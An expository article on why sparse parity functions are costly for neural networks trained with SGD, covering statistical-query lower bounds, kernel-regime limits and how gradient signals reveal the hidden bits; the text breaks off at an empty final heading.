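# How network width and training time change the cost of learning sparse parities with SGD

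## What is a sparse parity, and what does it take to learn one?

A parity function takes a string of bits and outputs one value if an even number of the bits are 1 and another if the number is odd. A sparse parity counts only a few of the bits. The learner sees random bit strings, each with its correct output, and has to work out which bits count. Computer scientists have studied this problem since at least the 1990s, in learning theory and cryptography, because a small amount of data is enough to identify those bits, but nobody knows a fast general way to find them when some of the data contains errors.

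Deep learning researchers have since adopted sparse parity as a test case. Neural networks can learn it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which improves a network through many small corrections to its weights. Theorists know a good deal about the minimum resources such methods need to learn a parity, so researchers can study how those resources are divided among network size, training time and the amount of data.

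### The problem

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the task with a light bulb. Of n switches, k control the bulb. Flipping any one of those k changes whether the bulb is on, whatever the positions of the others, and the remaining switches do nothing. Someone sets all n switches at random, records their positions and whether the bulb is on, and repeats this m times. The learner must identify the k working switches from that record.

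In symbols, each switch is a number $x_i$ equal to +1 or −1, and S is the hidden set of k working switches. The label is the product

$$y=\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i .$$

In a sparse parity, the label y is the product of k hidden coordinates of x, each equal to 1 or −1. Flipping any one of them flips the label, so y is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. The (n, k)-parity problem is to find the set S of hidden coordinates from examples (x, y), where the n coordinates of x are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1.

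### Why a nearly right guess scores 50%

Suppose k is 3, the hidden set is {1, 2, 3}, and a learner guesses {1, 2, 4}, getting two of the three switches right. The table lists the four equally likely settings of switches 3 and 4 when switches 1 and 2 are both +1.

| $x_3$ | $x_4$ | True label $x_1x_2x_3$ | Guess $x_1x_2x_4$ | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
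| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |

When $x_1x_2$ is −1 instead, both label columns flip sign and the last column doesn't change. So the guess is right half the time, the same as a coin toss.

The general reason is short. Multiply the label by the guess: every coordinate that appears in both becomes a square, which equals 1, and drops out. In the example only $x_3x_4$ survives, and it averages to zero. For any two different sets S and S′, the product is a parity over the coordinates that lie in exactly one of them. There is at least one such coordinate, it is a fair coin, and so the average is zero:

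$$\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)\right]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S'=S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Mathematicians call functions with this property orthogonal. A guess whose correlation with the label is c has accuracy (1 + c)/2, so every wrong set scores 50% and the right one scores 100%. Guessing fewer bits doesn't help either, since {1, 2} and {1} both score 50%. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, correlations cannot reveal which indices in a guess are correct, or how many, unless the whole guess is correct.

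Most targets are easier to learn than a sparse parity. If the bulb followed the majority vote of three hidden switches, each of them would match the bulb 75% of the time, so a learner could test the n switches one by one and keep the best three. If the bulb followed the parity of those three switches, each would match it only 50% of the time, the same as an irrelevant switch, so testing them one by one would not help.

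### Few examples, many candidates

With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 50 · 49 · 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible hidden sets. With k = 4 there are 230,300, and with k = 5 more than two million. For a fixed k the count grows roughly as n^k, so doubling n multiplies it by roughly 2^k.

Very little data is enough to identify the right set. A wrong set matches each random example with probability one half, so it survives m examples with probability $2^{-m}$. After 20 examples, the expected number of the 19,599 wrong sets still surviving is about 0.02. In *On learning k-parities with and without noise*, Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015) argue more generally that each new independent example halves, on average, the number of wrong sets still consistent with the data, so on the order of k log n examples suffice. Because different parities are orthogonal, a wrong set matches the labels only as often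 as a coin toss would. A few examples therefore rule it out, but its failure gives no information about which set to try next.

The obvious way to use those 20 examples is to try all 19,600 sets and keep the one that fits. This exhaustive search takes about $\binom{n}{k}$ checks, which for fixed $k$ grows as $n^k$, while the number of examples needed grows only as $\log n$.

### Gaussian elimination, and what label noise does to it

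With clean data, a learner can avoid the search. If each switch and label is recoded as 0 or 1, with 1 in place of −1, the label is the remainder when the sum of the hidden bits is divided by 2. Let $z_i$ be 1 if switch i is in S and 0 if not. Each example then gives a linear equation in n unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves the system by adding equations together until each unknown stands alone. Barak and colleagues report that this takes about n examples and on the order of $n^3$ operations. For 50 switches, that means a little over 50 examples and roughly 125,000 elementary steps. The exponent does not depend on k, so the method would find a hidden set of 25 switches as easily as one of three.

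Gaussian elimination uses about n examples, though about k log n would be enough. With only that smaller number, the fastest method known in 2015, which the literature credits to Dan Spielman, takes time of order $n^{k/2}$, according to *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015). Other methods use more examples to reduce the running time. One, by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, builds on a method of Buhrman, García-Soriano and Matsliah. To illustrate its main idea, suppose the 50 switches are divided into ten blocks of five. The three hidden switches lie in at most three blocks, and there are 120 ways to choose three blocks out of ten. Each choice leaves 15 unknowns, which Gaussian elimination handles at once. About 30 examples are then enough to tell the right solution from the false ones. The learner solves 120 small systems, where exhaustive search would check 19,600 sets, but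 needs about ten more examples.

This algebra depends on correct labels. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Elimination adds equations together, so one wrong label corrupts every equation it is added to, and the solution is useless. A learner could redraw the data until it got a batch with no wrong labels. With 50 examples, that happens about once in 200 tries, so redrawing is practical. With 500 switches and 500 examples, the chance is about one in $10^{23}$.

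Exhaustive search tolerates noise much better. The parity of the true set still matches about 90% of the labels, while that of any wrong set matches about 50%, so the learner needs only enough examples to tell the two rates apart. If $p$ is the probability that a label is wrong, the number of examples needed in principle grows like $k\log n/(1-2p)^2$. The search still has to check $\binom{n}{k}$ sets.

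Nobody has found a fast algorithm for learning noisy parities. When the hidden set can be any size, the fastest known algorithm is the one Blum, Kalai and Wasserman gave in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2003). It needs $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time and examples, only slightly better than trying all $2^n$ subsets. Sparse parities can be learned faster. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite an algorithm by Gregory Valiant that takes time of order $n^{0.8k}$ even when the noise rate is close to one half, and one by Grigorescu, Reyzin and Vempala that takes time close to $\binom{n}{k/2}$ when the noise is low. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) reports that earlier algorithms needed at least $\binom{n}{k/2}$ time at any noise rate, and presents a new algorithm for low noise.

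These savings are real, but k stays in the exponent. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2024) describes all the algorithms in the literature for a known k as taking time $n^{ck}$ for some constant c below 1. It poses the open challenge of finding a polynomial-time method for any k that grows with n, or proving that none exists. The common belief is that none exists, and that learning noisy sparse parities takes a number of steps on the order of n raised to some constant times k. Barak and colleagues trace the first explicit form of this conjecture to Michael Alekhnovich in 2003 and note that it covers even very small noise levels. Several cryptographic schemes rely on the conjecture, but it has been proved only for restricted classes of algorithms.

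Sparse parities are hard to learn in the sense that the computation required grows rapidly with k. For k = 3 it is $n^3$, which is manageable, and experimenters run such cases routinely.

### The network and its training

The networks in most of this research have two layers. For an input x of n bits, the output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{r}u_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)+\beta .$$

Each of the r terms is a neuron, and r is the width of the network. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the input bits with its own weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ, the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer combines the neurons with weights $u_j$ and adds a constant β. The network has about rn weights. With width 100 and 50 inputs, for example, the first layer has 5,000. The sign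 of f(x) is the network's prediction of the label.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Barak and colleagues mostly use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. At each step SGD takes a batch of B examples, computes the average loss on them, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\left(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\right).$$

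Here θ stands for all the weights, ℓ for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient, written with ∇, is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the weights. T is the number of steps, and m is the number of labelled examples.

In online training every batch is fresh, so T steps with batches of size B use m = T × B examples. A run of 10,000 steps with batches of 32 uses 320,000 examples, although 20 are enough in principle for n = 50 and k = 3. In offline training the learner reuses a fixed set of m examples, so the number of steps no longer determines the amount of data. Barak and colleagues work mainly online, while Edelman and colleagues study the offline case, with datasets from 100 to a million examples. A network trained offline may memorise its dataset and still do no better than chance on new inputs, a risk that online training avoids.

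### Three neurons are enough for a known set

One might suspect that parities are hard for networks because they are complicated functions. They are not, once S is known. Let s be the sum of the hidden coordinates. For k = 3, s can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the label is −1, +1, −1, +1 in that order. The label is thus a zigzag function of a single number, and ReLU neurons draw zigzags easily, since each one contributes a bend:

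$$f(x)=-1+\sigma(s+3)-2\,\sigma(s+1)+2\,\sigma(s-1).$$

At s = 1, for instance, this gives −1 + 4 − 4 + 0 = −1, which is correct, as are the other three values. For general k, the zigzag has k straight pieces, and k neurons plus the output constant produce it. The weights on the other n − k inputs are zero, so the required width does not depend on n. Barak and colleagues point out that a single neuron with a sine activation can represent a parity of any k.

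*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) starts from the difference between representing a parity and learning it. A network with width of order k can represent a known parity whatever the input size, but finding S, the set of k relevant inputs, through noisy gradients can take far more resources.

With 50 switches, there are 19,600 versions of the three-neuron network, identical except for which switches have nonzero weights. If the hidden set is {1, 2, 3}, the version that uses switches 1, 2 and 4 outputs +1 or −1 on every input and is wrong on half of them. Its hinge loss is therefore 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, an average of 1. A network that outputs zero on every input also has a loss of 1, so getting two of the three switches right does not reduce the loss.

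SGD still finds the hidden set on small cases, through a build-up in the weights that does not show in the loss. Barak and colleagues trained networks of 100 ReLU neurons on the (50, 3) problem with up to 49% of the training labels flipped at random. The networks still learned the hidden bits, as their accuracy on clean labels showed, although training took much longer at high noise and small batch sizes. Gaussian elimination would have failed at a small fraction of that noise, which suggests that the networks are not using it in the usual experiments with clean labels either. SGD averages over many examples, and theorists can prove a minimum cost of about $n^k$ for methods that work from averages.

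## Why are sparse parities costly for gradient training?

In 1998 Michael Kearns, who was looking for learning methods that survive noisy data, defined what it means to learn from averages. In his model the learner never sees an example. It chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and sends it to an oracle, which replies with some number v within τ of the true average:

$$\left|v-\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x,y)]\right|\le\tau .$$

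Such a request is a statistical query (SQ), and τ is its tolerance. For example, the query φ(x, y) = x₇y measures how strongly switch 7 agrees with the bulb. The oracle may return any number within τ of the true average, including the one least helpful to the learner. The tolerance represents the error from estimating that average with limited data. An average over m random examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to roughly 100 examples and a tolerance of 0.01 to roughly 10,000.

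Gaussian elimination can't be used in this model because it combines individual examples, but exhaustive search can. For each candidate set S′, the learner queries the average of y times the parity of S′. The result is near 1 for the right set and near 0 for every other. This takes one query per candidate, and a counting argument shows that no method can succeed with far fewer queries of this accuracy.

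### A gradient is a bundle of queries

Let P be the number of trainable weights in a network, about rn for a two-layer network of width r. The gradient has one entry per weight, and each entry is an average over the data of some function of x and y, which makes it a statistical query. Take the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)² and write $g_i(x)$ for the slope of the network's output with respect to weight $\theta_i$. The entry for that weight is

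$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,g_i(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g_i(x)\big].$$

The first average does not involve the label, so anyone could compute it from random inputs alone. All of the gradient's information about the hidden set is therefore in the second average, the correlation between the label and $g_i$. The same is true of the hinge loss early in training, because its slope is −y as long as the output stays between −1 and 1.

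One training step therefore amounts to P queries, and T steps to PT. For width 100 and 50 inputs, that is about 5,000 queries per step. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) that an SQ learner with PT queries can imitate the whole run if the batches are large relative to the rounding error in the gradients.

### The counting argument

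Take any function g with values between −1 and 1, such as one of the $g_i$ after suitable scaling. For each set S, let $c_S=\mathbb{E}[g(x)\chi_S(x)]$ be its correlation with the parity of S, known as a Fourier coefficient. Now subtract from g its component along every parity and square what remains. Products of different parities average to zero, so nearly all the terms vanish:

$$0\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(g-\sum_S c_S\chi_S\Big)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}[g^2]-\sum_S c_S^2 .$$

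Since g² is at most 1, the squared correlations of g with all parities sum to at most 1. So g can correlate strongly with a few parities or weakly with many, but not strongly with many.

Fewer than 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with g larger than τ. At a tolerance of τ = 0.1, one query can therefore distinguish fewer than 100 parities from pure noise. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate parities, and zero is a permitted reply for at least 19,501 of them.

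Now imagine a training run in which the oracle always replies zero to the part of the gradient that involves the label. The weights still move, because the label-free part still pushes them, but their path depends only on where they started. Call this the blank run. It contains PT queries, and each of them could have exposed fewer than 1/τ² parities. So if

$$\frac{PT}{\tau^2}\le\binom nk,$$

at least one k-sparse parity went unexposed throughout. Suppose that this parity is the real target. Zero was then a permitted reply to every query, so the oracle can make real training follow the blank run step for step, and the final network contains no information about the target. It doesn't help the learner that it may choose later queries in the light of earlier replies, since all the earlier replies were zero.

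One complication remains. The starting weights are random, and different starting points may miss different parities. Edelman and colleagues deal with this by averaging. For a single query, the squared correlation averaged over all candidate sets is at most $1/\binom nk$. Adding up over PT queries, the expected value of the largest squared correlation is at most $PT/\binom nk$. Some particular set must do no better than this average over random starts, and Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean) turns the average into a probability. The result is their Proposition 3. If

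$$\frac{PT}{\tau^2\,\delta}\le\frac12\binom nk,$$

then there is an (n, k)-parity for which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the first T steps of SGD are statistically independent of the target.

Edelman and colleagues use r for what is called P here, but r is the width in the rest of their paper. Reading it as the width would understate the number of queries by a factor of n. Their proof sets aside half of the tolerance for sampling error, and the last step then seems to need 1/4 instead of 1/2. This does not change the scaling.

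### A joint bill for size, time, data and luck

Edelman and colleagues note that about 1/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate every gradient entry to precision τ. In online training those are the examples in one batch of size B. In full-batch offline training, B is the size of the dataset. Putting τ² ≈ 1/B into the proposition, a learner that wants to succeed on every parity with probability better than δ must satisfy, roughly,

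$$P\times T\times B\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\delta}{2}\binom nk .$$

Each step passes B examples through P weights, so the left side of the inequality is, up to a constant, the amount of arithmetic in the run. The inequality constrains only the product, so a learner can satisfy it with a larger network, more steps, bigger batches or a lower chance of success. In principle, a network with about n^k weights could learn in few steps from few examples, and a network with n^(k/2) weights could learn in few steps from n^(k/2) examples. Similarly, a learner that tests a random 1% of the candidate sets does 1% of the work and succeeds 1% of the time. Whether ordinary training can make these tradeoffs depends on how the experimenter sets up the network.

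For the small problems common in experiments, the bound is vacuous. Take n = 50, k = 3, width 100 and τ = 0.1. The first layer has 5,000 weights, and each can expose up to 100 parities, so a single step allows up to 500,000 exposures, while there are only 19,600 candidates. Even one neuron with 50 weights gets past the bound on its second step. This does not mean that one neuron can learn the parity in two steps, because real neurons fall far short of what the argument assumes. It assumes that each weight uses its whole correlation budget on k-sparse parities, each just above the detection threshold, and that no two weights cover the same candidate.

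The same counting gives a severe bound at n = 1,000 and k = 10, where there are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidate parities. With width 100 and τ = 0.1 as before, the network has 100,000 weights. There is then some parity about which, with probability at least one half, the weights contain no information for the first 6.6 × 10¹⁵ steps. At a million steps per second, that is about 200 years. Raising the network to 10¹² weights and the batch to a million examples lowers the figure to about 66,000 steps, but each step requires 10¹¹ times as much arithmetic, so the total amount of arithmetic is unchanged.

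The bound is most useful for describing scaling. For fixed k, the required resources grow like the number of candidates, roughly as n^k. Each neuron has n weights, so the requirement counted in neurons grows like n^(k−1).

The number of neurons can still overstate how many different queries a network makes, since a thousand neurons with identical weights all send the same ones. Singh and colleagues correct for this with effective width, which counts the distinct directions that the neurons' activities span at a given resolution. They study two-layer networks whose first-layer weights do not change when every gradient reply is zero. To learn sparse parities, these networks need a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights to be at least about n^(k−1)τ² at initialization, up to logarithmic factors. Below that level, every gradient reply is zero for some targets, so the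 weights never change, however many steps the network takes. Extra steps help in this model only if the learner uses them to average over fresh examples and so lower τ.

### If the features never move

A different lower bound applies to networks whose hidden layer barely changes during training, as can happen when the network is very wide. In this kernel regime the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, its output has the form

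$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x),$$

where K is a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs and training sets only the coefficients $\alpha_i$. The m functions $K(x_i,\cdot)$ do not depend on the hidden set, because the inputs are random bits whatever the target is.

These m functions span a space of at most m dimensions, and the budget argument applies to each dimension separately. One direction has squared correlations with all parities that sum to at most 1, so m directions have at most m in total. Spread over $\binom nk$ candidates, the average parity has at most a fraction $m/\binom nk$ of its squared length inside the space. The rest is error that no choice of coefficients can remove:

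$$\text{average squared error}\;\ge\;1-\frac{m}{\binom nk}.$$

A model that always outputs zero has error 1. To halve that error on average across the possible parities, a kernel method needs at least half as many examples as there are possible hidden sets. For n = 50 and k = 3, that is at least 9,800 examples, although 20 are enough in principle to identify the hidden set.

This inequality does not involve width, the number of steps or noise. Even with infinite width, unlimited time and exact arithmetic, a kernel method needs on the order of n^k examples. Edelman and colleagues state the bound in this form and credit it to Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), whose *Approximate is Good Enough* studies how many fixed features a linear model needs to fit every function in a class when some error is allowed. The bound appears to be tight for k = 2, where a result by Telgarsky, cited by Edelman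 and colleagues, reaches error ε in the kernel regime with about n²/ε examples.

Barak and colleagues trained small networks, some with a single neuron, on sparse parities. They point out that no fixed kernel at those widths is expressive enough to fit all sparse parities with a large margin, so the networks must have changed their features to suit the hidden set.

### Noise that is random and not hostile

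Unlike the kernel argument, Proposition 3 assumes an oracle that returns the worst answer within its error tolerance. Sampling noise instead falls on both sides of the true value and partly cancels over many steps. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, therefore caution that the SQ result does not directly apply to ordinary gradient descent or SGD.

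Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, replaced the hostile oracle with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, which they added to every update. They compared two runs of the same network, one on the true labels and one on labels set by coin tosses. If the noise drowns the difference between the two gradients at each step, the two final networks are statistically almost the same, and the network trained on coin tosses is obviously at chance. For a k-sparse parity with a randomly chosen hidden set, their theorem gives

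$$\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\frac12+\frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1B+\binom nk^{-1}\right)^{1/4},$$

where J is the total length of the updates that the network would make on coin-toss labels.

The bound is weaker without the adversarial oracle. At n = 1,000 and k = 10, with exact averages in place of batches, its last factor is about one in 700,000. The theorem therefore does not rule out full accuracy once J is about 360,000 times σ, a much weaker requirement than 10¹⁵ steps. The qualitative picture is the same. Abbe and Sandon conclude that full gradient descent with polynomial resources and noise that is not too small can learn random k-sparse parities only if k stays bounded as n grows. When the hidden set may have any size, they prove that gradient descent fails even with up to $2^{n/10}$ steps and exponentially small noise. This noise is on the gradients, and Gaussian elimination would still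 work with the same amount on the labels.

### Some parity, or every parity?

Proposition 3 shows only that the learner fails on at least one parity. It cannot be extended to every parity for all learners, since a program that always outputs the parity of switches 1, 2 and 3 learns that parity instantly. But the counting argument behind it also limits how many parities a given learner can learn from one starting point. If the queries in the blank run can expose only 1% of the candidates, the learner cannot learn any of the other 99% from that starting point.

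With standard initialisation, showing that training fails on a random sparse parity is mostly enough to show that it fails on any particular one. The first-layer weights are all drawn independently from the same distribution, so reordering the input bits does not change the distribution of the starting network. Training is then equally likely to succeed on every hidden set of size k, so if it fails on the average set, it fails on each. Abbe and Sandon use this symmetry to extend results from random targets to particular ones.

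The symmetry argument gives only a weak bound when there are few sets of the given size. The parity of all n input bits is the only one of its size, so the bound is trivial, yet in practice gradient training fails on it already at moderate n. Shoshani and Shamir proved a result that covers this case, for a two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian starting weights and Gaussian noise on each update, trained to maximise the correlation between its output and the label. For a random neuron, the mean squared correlation between its on/off pattern and the parity of S is below $6e^{-|S|/4}$. This makes the gradient so small that the weights move almost at random, and the network's correlation with the label stays below $e^{-|S|/18}$ with high probability unless the width, the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in |S|.

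This theorem holds for each fixed parity, but only when the hidden set is large. With 1,000 inputs, width 100, noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 10,000 steps, its condition requires a hidden set of about 945 switches. The theorem therefore does not apply to k = 3 or k = 10, and for sparse parities the symmetry argument remains the better reason to think that no particular set is easy to learn.

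### How a network can get around the bound

A learner that sees individual examples can use Gaussian elimination, and a gradient computed from a single example may contain that example almost intact. Abbe and Sandon used this to prove that SGD with batches of one can learn any parity in polynomial time, whatever the size of the hidden set. They designed a polynomial-size network whose starting weights do not depend on the target. SGD's updates write information from the examples into weights that act as memory, and other parts of the network carry out a fixed computation on it. In effect, the network runs a conventional learning algorithm, with SGD reading and writing its memory. The construction still works with small random errors in every update.

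This route also works with larger batches if the arithmetic is precise enough. Abbe and colleagues showed that SGD can imitate any learning method that works from examples, provided that the error ρ in each gradient entry is below 1/(8B), where B is the batch size. Suppose B is 32 and the learner measures the fraction of the batch that has some yes-or-no property. The true fraction is a multiple of 1/32, so the learner can round a slightly inaccurate measurement to get the exact count. It then finds a string of leading bits that only one example in the batch begins with. For each remaining position, it measures the fraction of the batch that begins with that string and has a 1 there. This fraction is either 0 or 1/32, which gives the bit, so the learner recovers the complete example.

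The network can store each reply in a weight. If its output includes a term w·Φ(x) with w starting at zero, one gradient step sets w to an average of Φ over the examples that the network gets wrong. Full-batch gradient descent can do the same when ρ is below 1/(8m), where m is the size of the dataset. Once Bρ² exceeds a constant times a logarithm of the size of the run, SGD is no more powerful than an SQ learner. Between those two conditions, SGD's power is unknown.

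For batches of 32, the condition is an error below 1/256. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is far more accurate than that, so rounding error does not confine everyday SGD to statistical queries. If anything keeps it close to them, it is the kind of network that people train. Abbe and colleagues say that their constructions need a carefully built network with a particular initialisation, and that these look nothing like current deep learning practice. They also cite work showing that even a mild restriction, such as an output close to zero at the start, can change what gradient training can learn.

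Nobody has proved an n^k lower bound for plain SGD on a standard, randomly initialised network with clean labels and small batches. With noisy labels, though, the possible ways around an n^k cost are much less promising. SGD on any network, however contrived, is itself an algorithm that learns from T × B examples, so it cannot beat the best algorithm for noisy parities, and the running time of every known algorithm for that problem has k in the exponent.

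## How does SGD find the hidden bits while the loss stays flat?

The average gradient depends on the hidden set from the first step of training, but too weakly to detect in a batch of ordinary size. This dependence pushes the weights on the hidden bits in a consistent direction, so its effect builds up over many steps while the sampling errors partly cancel. The loss falls only when these weights have grown large enough to outweigh the combined effect of all the others.

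### The first gradient of one neuron

The simplest case Barak and colleagues analyse is a single ReLU neuron σ(w·x) with every weight equal to 1 and no bias. They use the correlation loss, −y f(x), which decreases as the output agrees more strongly with the label.

Take n odd, so that ties cannot occur. The neuron is active, meaning that its weighted sum is positive, exactly when most of the switches are at +1. Its output changes with weight $w_i$ at the rate $x_i$ while it is active, and not at all otherwise. The average gradient for weight i is therefore

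$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1[x_1+\dots+x_n>0]\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

If switch i is hidden, $x_i$ appears twice in the product $y\,x_i$ and drops out, which leaves the parity of the other k − 1 hidden switches. If switch i is not hidden, $y\,x_i$ is a parity of k + 1 switches:

$$y\,x_i=\begin{cases}\chi_{S\setminus\{i\}}(x) & \text{if } i\in S\\ \chi_{S\cup\{i\}}(x) & \text{if } i\notin S.\end{cases}$$

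The neuron's activity indicator (1 if active, 0 if not) equals ½ + ½ Maj(x), where Maj(x) is +1 or −1 according to the majority of the input bits. The constant ½ is uncorrelated with any nonempty parity, so each entry of the gradient is, up to sign, half of a Fourier coefficient of the majority function. The coefficient's order is the number of bits in its parity, which is k − 1 for weights on hidden bits and k + 1 for weights on the other bits.

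With n = 5 and the hidden set {1, 2}, we can count the coefficients by hand. Of the 32 switch settings, only the 16 with more +1s than −1s contribute. For switch 1, $y\,x_1$ equals $x_2$. For switch 3, $y\,x_3$ equals $x_1x_2x_3$.

| Switches at −1 | Settings | Sum of $x_2$ | Sum of $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | −2 |

Dividing the totals by 32 gives 0.1875 and −0.0625. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore raises the weights on switches 1 and 2 by 0.1875η and lowers the other three by 0.0625η. One exact gradient identifies the hidden set, even though a single ReLU neuron cannot represent a parity of two switches.

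### How faint the signal is

The majority function treats all switches alike, so its coefficients of a given order are all equal. By the budget argument of the previous section, the squares of the $\binom nj$ coefficients of order j add up to at most 1, so each coefficient is at most $\binom nj^{-1/2}$, which shrinks like $n^{-j/2}$. Majority comes within a constant factor of this limit at every odd order. For even k, the gradient therefore scales as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ on the hidden switches and $n^{-(k+1)/2}$ on the others. The exact ratio between the two is (n − k)/(k − 1), which is 3 in the example above. It follows from a closed formula that Barak and colleagues take from Ryan O'Donnell's textbook on Boolean functions.

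Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two magnitudes the Fourier gap, γ. They prove that for majority it is at least $0.03\,(n-1)^{-(k-1)/2}$ when n is at least 4k. They also prove that if a gradient estimate is within γ/2 of the true gradient on every coordinate, its k largest entries are exactly those of the hidden bits. Such an estimate takes on the order of log n/γ² examples, or about $n^{k-1}$ ignoring the logarithm.

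The next table gives the exact values for 51 switches. Its last column gives the number of examples at which the sampling error of a gradient entry is as large as the signal. Reliably telling the hidden switches apart from all the others takes perhaps ten times as many examples.

| k | Gradient on a hidden switch | Gradient on any other | Examples for signal to equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
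| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 93 million |

This neuron comes close to the statistical-query limit of the previous section. It has n weights, takes one step and needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples, so the product of the three is about $n^k$. Singh and colleagues find that a number of neurons proportional to k is enough at this precision. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves a sample count of the same order for a full two-layer network trained with a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

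Label noise weakens the signal without changing its pattern. If each label is wrong with probability p, every entry of the average gradient is multiplied by 1 − 2p. With 49% of labels wrong, this factor is 0.02, so estimating the gradient with the same relative precision takes 2,500 times as many examples. This fits the experiments in which networks still learned the hidden bits at that noise level, but much more slowly.

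### What a bias is for

Majority gives no signal when k is odd. Flipping every switch flips the majority but leaves the parity of an even number of switches unchanged. The average of majority times an even-order parity is therefore zero, because each setting cancels against its opposite. For odd k, both k − 1 and k + 1 are even, so the gradient is zero on every weight. The same cancellation occurs for any weights, as long as the neuron has no bias. Barak and colleagues report that some variants of their set-up failed for odd k for this reason.

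A bias breaks the symmetry. Shoshani and Shamir treat it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which makes its effect easy to calculate. Suppose there are 50 switches, k is 3, and the bias and all the weights are 1. Multiplying the label by the constant input does not change the label, so the learner in effect faces a parity of four inputs out of 51. The gradients are then the same as in the k = 4 row above, 0.0011 against 0.00007.

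That bias is too small. The sum of 50 random switches is typically about 7 in size, so a bias of 1 barely moves the threshold. With a bias of −7, the neuron is active on only 16% of inputs, and the gradients become 0.0050 on the hidden switches and 0.0002 on the others. The signal then matches the noise after about 6,600 examples, compared with 380,000 for a bias of 1. So for odd k, the gradients on the hidden switches are again of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ if the bias is comparable to the typical size of the weighted sum.

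Adding a bias to the neurons doesn't help when the hidden set is large. Shoshani and Shamir's exponential bound on a neuron's signal still holds when the neuron has a Gaussian bias, with a constant of 8 instead of 6.

### Random weights and other activations

Real networks do not start with all weights equal to 1. If each weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, the neuron takes the majority of $w_1x_1,\dots,w_nx_n$, and its gradient changes only in sign, not in magnitude. For every hidden switch, the sign of the update relative to the weight's current sign depends on the same quantity, the neuron's output weight times the product of all k hidden weights. The hidden weights in each neuron therefore either all grow or all shrink at the first step. When k is even, they grow in about half of the neurons, and in those neurons the average gradient slightly shrinks every other weight. Barak and colleagues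 based a convergence proof for ReLU networks on this case, with even k and very large batches.

The gradients have no closed formula when the weights are drawn from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, so Barak and colleagues computed them by averaging over all 32,768 inputs at n = 15. In a non-negligible fraction of random draws, the gap was comparable to majority's. They used a weaker definition of the gap here, the largest entry on a hidden switch minus the largest entry elsewhere, which guarantees only that one hidden switch stands out. No one has proved that the relevant coefficients are large enough for such weights, and this is the main obstacle to extending their theorem to the starting weights used in practice.

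The activation function also matters. The derivative of a ReLU is a step function, which has sizeable high-order Fourier coefficients that help SGD find the hidden bits. With the polynomial activation $z^k$, the derivative has degree k − 1, so it has no correlation with any parity of order k + 1, and the gradient on the irrelevant bits is exactly zero. On a hidden bit, the gradient is k! times the product of the other hidden weights, up to sign. But the typical size of the derivative grows like $n^{(k-1)/2}$ and the noise grows with it, so the signal relative to the noise is of the same order as before.

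If the activation's degree is too low, the gradient carries no signal about the hidden bits. For example, the derivative of $z^2$ is linear, so a two-layer network with this activation has zero average gradient for any k above 2. Adding layers can fix this if they train together. A three-layer network with squared activations can represent a four-bit parity as a parity of two parities. Training only its first layer would fail because the gradient would contain no information about the hidden bits. When all the layers train together, the first layer's gradient also passes through the later layer, which raises the gradient's degree. Barak and colleagues found that such networks learned four-bit parities and that four-layer ones learned six-bit parities.

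### Adding up a faint signal

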